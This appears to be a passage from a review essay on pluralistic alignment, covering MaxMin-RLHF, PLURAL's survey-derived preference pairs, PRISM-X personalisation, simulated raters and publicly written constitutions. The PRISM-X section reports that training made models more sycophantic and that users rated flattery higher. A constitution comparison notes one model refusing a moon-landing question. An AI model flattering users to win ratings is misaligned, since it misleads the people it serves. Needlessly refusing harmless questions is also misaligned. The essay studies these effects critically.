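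A model can also present several views in one answer. Such answers are longer, and someone must choose which views to include. They also can't satisfy both people who want a recipe shared and people who want it withheld. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) found only four works that met their criteria for testing whether models cover the views people hold. None of the four tested coverage separately for countries or subgroups.

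Chakraborty and colleagues instead try to protect the worst-off group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It retrains each reward model on its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, at each step raising the score of the group with the lowest score.

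The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The first number in each cell is for the first group and the second is for the other group, which is the minority in the ten-to-one column.

| Test | One reward model, groups 10:1 | One reward model, groups 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
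| 3 | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF looks far better for the minority than the ten-to-one model, but it seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the middle column is a fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gains 8 points in the first test but only 2 or 3 in the others. With 50 test prompts, one prompt changes the score by 2 points.

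In a smaller experiment with an 80:20 split, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short, while ordinary training did not account for length. In many real conflicts, no single output can satisfy both groups. The method also compares scores between groups, although a group's choices determine only the differences between its own scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well but could change which group counts as worst off.

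### How PLURAL turns a survey into preference pairs

Preference data from many countries is expensive to collect, so *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds it from existing survey answers. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, *PLURAL* keeps the 41 about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient. It drops questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits.

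They then picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For every respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's background and answers, and it invented five situations in which someone might ask for advice. It also wrote one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. A model then expanded both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

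In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against joining and recommends reporting the danger through official channels.

Agarwal and colleagues' total of about 500,000 pairs looks too high, because 100 people, 41 question groups and five situations give 20,500 pairs per country, or 410,000 in all.

To check whether the pairs kept the differences between countries, the researchers tried to predict a respondent's country from the difference between the preferred and rejected replies. They were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% using the original survey answers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, because the test covered only five of the 20 countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Local details in the replies may also have helped the predictions, because subtracting one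 reply from the other removes a place name that appears in both, but not one that appears only in the preferred reply.

The researchers also read 50 of the pairs and judged that 98% matched the respondent's survey answers. The invented details were less reliable. For example, one situation involved a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### What the country models learned

For each of the five countries, Agarwal and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on about 18,000 preference pairs. They tested the adapted models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as how much people value competition or planning ahead. GPT-5 Mini scored the models' answers on the same scale, and the error was the average distance between those scores and the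 country's GLOBE scores.

Training cut the error by 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country cut it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. The survey answers also seem to matter, since training on pairs generated from invented personas cut the error for India by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of survey-based pairs. The benefit depends on the starting model. For Brazil, training two Qwen models on the survey-based pairs cut the error by only 6% to 7%.

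The best result was for India, where the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. The real profiles of the five countries differ from one another by 0.494 on average, so the India model was still almost twice as far from India's real profile as one country's profile typically is from another's.

Much of the improvement may not be specific to any country, because the five adapted models differed from one another by only 0.089 on average. If the India model was typical, replacing it with another country's model would raise the error for India by at most about 0.09, which would preserve about three-quarters of the gain. Training may mainly have moved the models away from a default that suited none of the five countries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted models kept only 18% of the variation between countries. Supervised training on the preferred replies kept up to 30%, so DPO caused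 some of the loss.

In the human evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan read pairs of answers and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil was not significant. They chose it over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the differences would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

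An answer can also seem typical because it matches a stereotype. The evaluators separately chose the answer that fitted their own values, but the researchers did not analyse these choices because the samples were too small to represent a country. About three-quarters of the Indian evaluators were under 30, and a similar share were men.

National averages hide minority views for the same reason that pooled ratings do. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the national average of 50%. PLURAL keeps individual respondents' answers, so a developer could train on those from smaller groups, but a community that makes up 1% of a country would have about one respondent.

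All the pairs are in English. Agarwal and colleagues chose this to separate values from language, but the experiment does not show whether a model trained this way would express the same values in Hindi or Shona.

The survey answers also contain little knowledge. If a respondent's answers show that they value tradition, a model might invent a question about a grandmother's remedy, but the model would have to supply the remedy itself.

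### Personalised training with real people

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting models to individuals instead of groups. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated answers for the original PRISM dataset two years earlier.

Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was a personalised version that learned a set of shared components and a separate mix of them for each participant, then added the resulting ten artificial tokens to the start of that person's prompts. The fourth received a written description of the person instead of extra training.

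| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The ratings cover the whole conversation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Personalised training beat pooled training by only about 1.5 points, and the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the full conversation. The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to large commercial models, because the researchers used small models and did not optimise the prompts.

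Pooling may still do substantial harm to some participants, even though the average gain was only 1.5 points. That average could mean that everyone gained slightly, or that a tenth of participants gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing. PRISM's participants were also English-speaking and disproportionately Western, so many of them may have wanted similar things. The result is therefore little evidence of how pooling affects a community whose values differ sharply from those of the other raters.

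Some of the improvement came from longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen, and both trained models wrote more than the unmodified one. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the unmodified model, but much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. Training also made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered and agreed with users too readily, and people rated such answers higher. A model trained on a community's ratings could therefore learn to flatter its members as well as to respect their values.

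Participants found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on preferences they had stated or ratings they had given (74 out of 100) than when it was inferred from their demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53 out of 100). This is a reason to let people choose a community setting themselves rather than assign one by location or language.

### Models in place of raters

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant, based on their background and their own description of their values. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost exactly, although one version swapped the top two.

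They were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read that person's real conversations. When it held its own conversations, it was right 32.3% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. People are not perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

The simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model best 7.2% of the time. Human participants slightly preferred the last position. The simulated users also chose a narrower range of topics than the humans did. They favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, and groups of conversations about abortion or immigration to the UK came only from humans.

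These results weaken the evidence from MaxMin-RLHF, because real raters are less consistent than GPT-4 following an instruction, so sorting them into groups would probably be harder. They also suggest that simulated raters are more useful for rough comparisons of models than for learning what a small community wants. GPT-4o had detailed profiles of people who mostly resembled well-documented populations. It would probably do worse at simulating a Ticuna elder, because its training data contains very little about the elder's community. Newer models or specially trained simulators may do better, but someone would have to check them against real members of the community.

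### Rules written by the public

People can also give feedback as written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model first revises its answers to follow a list of principles, called a constitution, and learns from the revisions. In a second stage, a model instead of a human rater uses the principles to choose the better of two answers. A rule can cover an answer that no rater has seen, such as one that reveals a restricted recipe.

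For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write such a list. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the recruiting company could not match it by race, and the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and added 1,127 of their own. Moderators removed duplicates, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not meet, leaving 275 statements.

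Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, rather than simply counting votes. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, about 76% of all participants would agree, but the score would be only 0.38. The statement would fail, because the cut-off was about 0.72.

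The scoring lets either group block a rule, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly fair in describing the process as a kind of rule by the majority. But the scoring also keeps out rules that matter to only one group, and a community with ten members in the sample would be too small to form its own group. A request to protect that community's ceremonies could fail because most other participants passed on it.

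Anthropic (2023) reports that the public constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its ideas with the company's own. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The model with the public rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ stereotype test, with an especially large drop for disability. The two models scored almost identically on general knowledge and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public rules explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

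The public rules made the model's answers to political survey questions 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality. Similarity to the public's survey answers is therefore a poor test of whether a model follows rules about its behavior, and Huang and colleagues did not measure that directly.

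A later exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), reached more countries. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the US, and everyone had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements centred on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

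OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes, but its staff decided which to adopt, and it did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected their views. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, and postponed a decision on erotica. These changes were to a document, the Model Spec, and unlike Huang and colleagues, OpenAI did not report training two models to measure the effect of the public's input.

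Both exercises looked for rules that most people could accept. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose recording disagreement as well. If a dispute about values persists after discussion and divides identifiable groups, the constitution would mark the rule as contested and include the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing. So far, they have tested the process only in a computer simulation, where the rules stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith citizens held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee.

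Beltoft and colleagues leave developers to decide what a model does with a contested rule. The model could present both positions, refer the question to a person, or follow the main wording by default and the minority's wording in services built for that group. The last option would not protect the bark recipe in the invented Ticuna case, because the strangers the community wants to keep it from would be using the default version.
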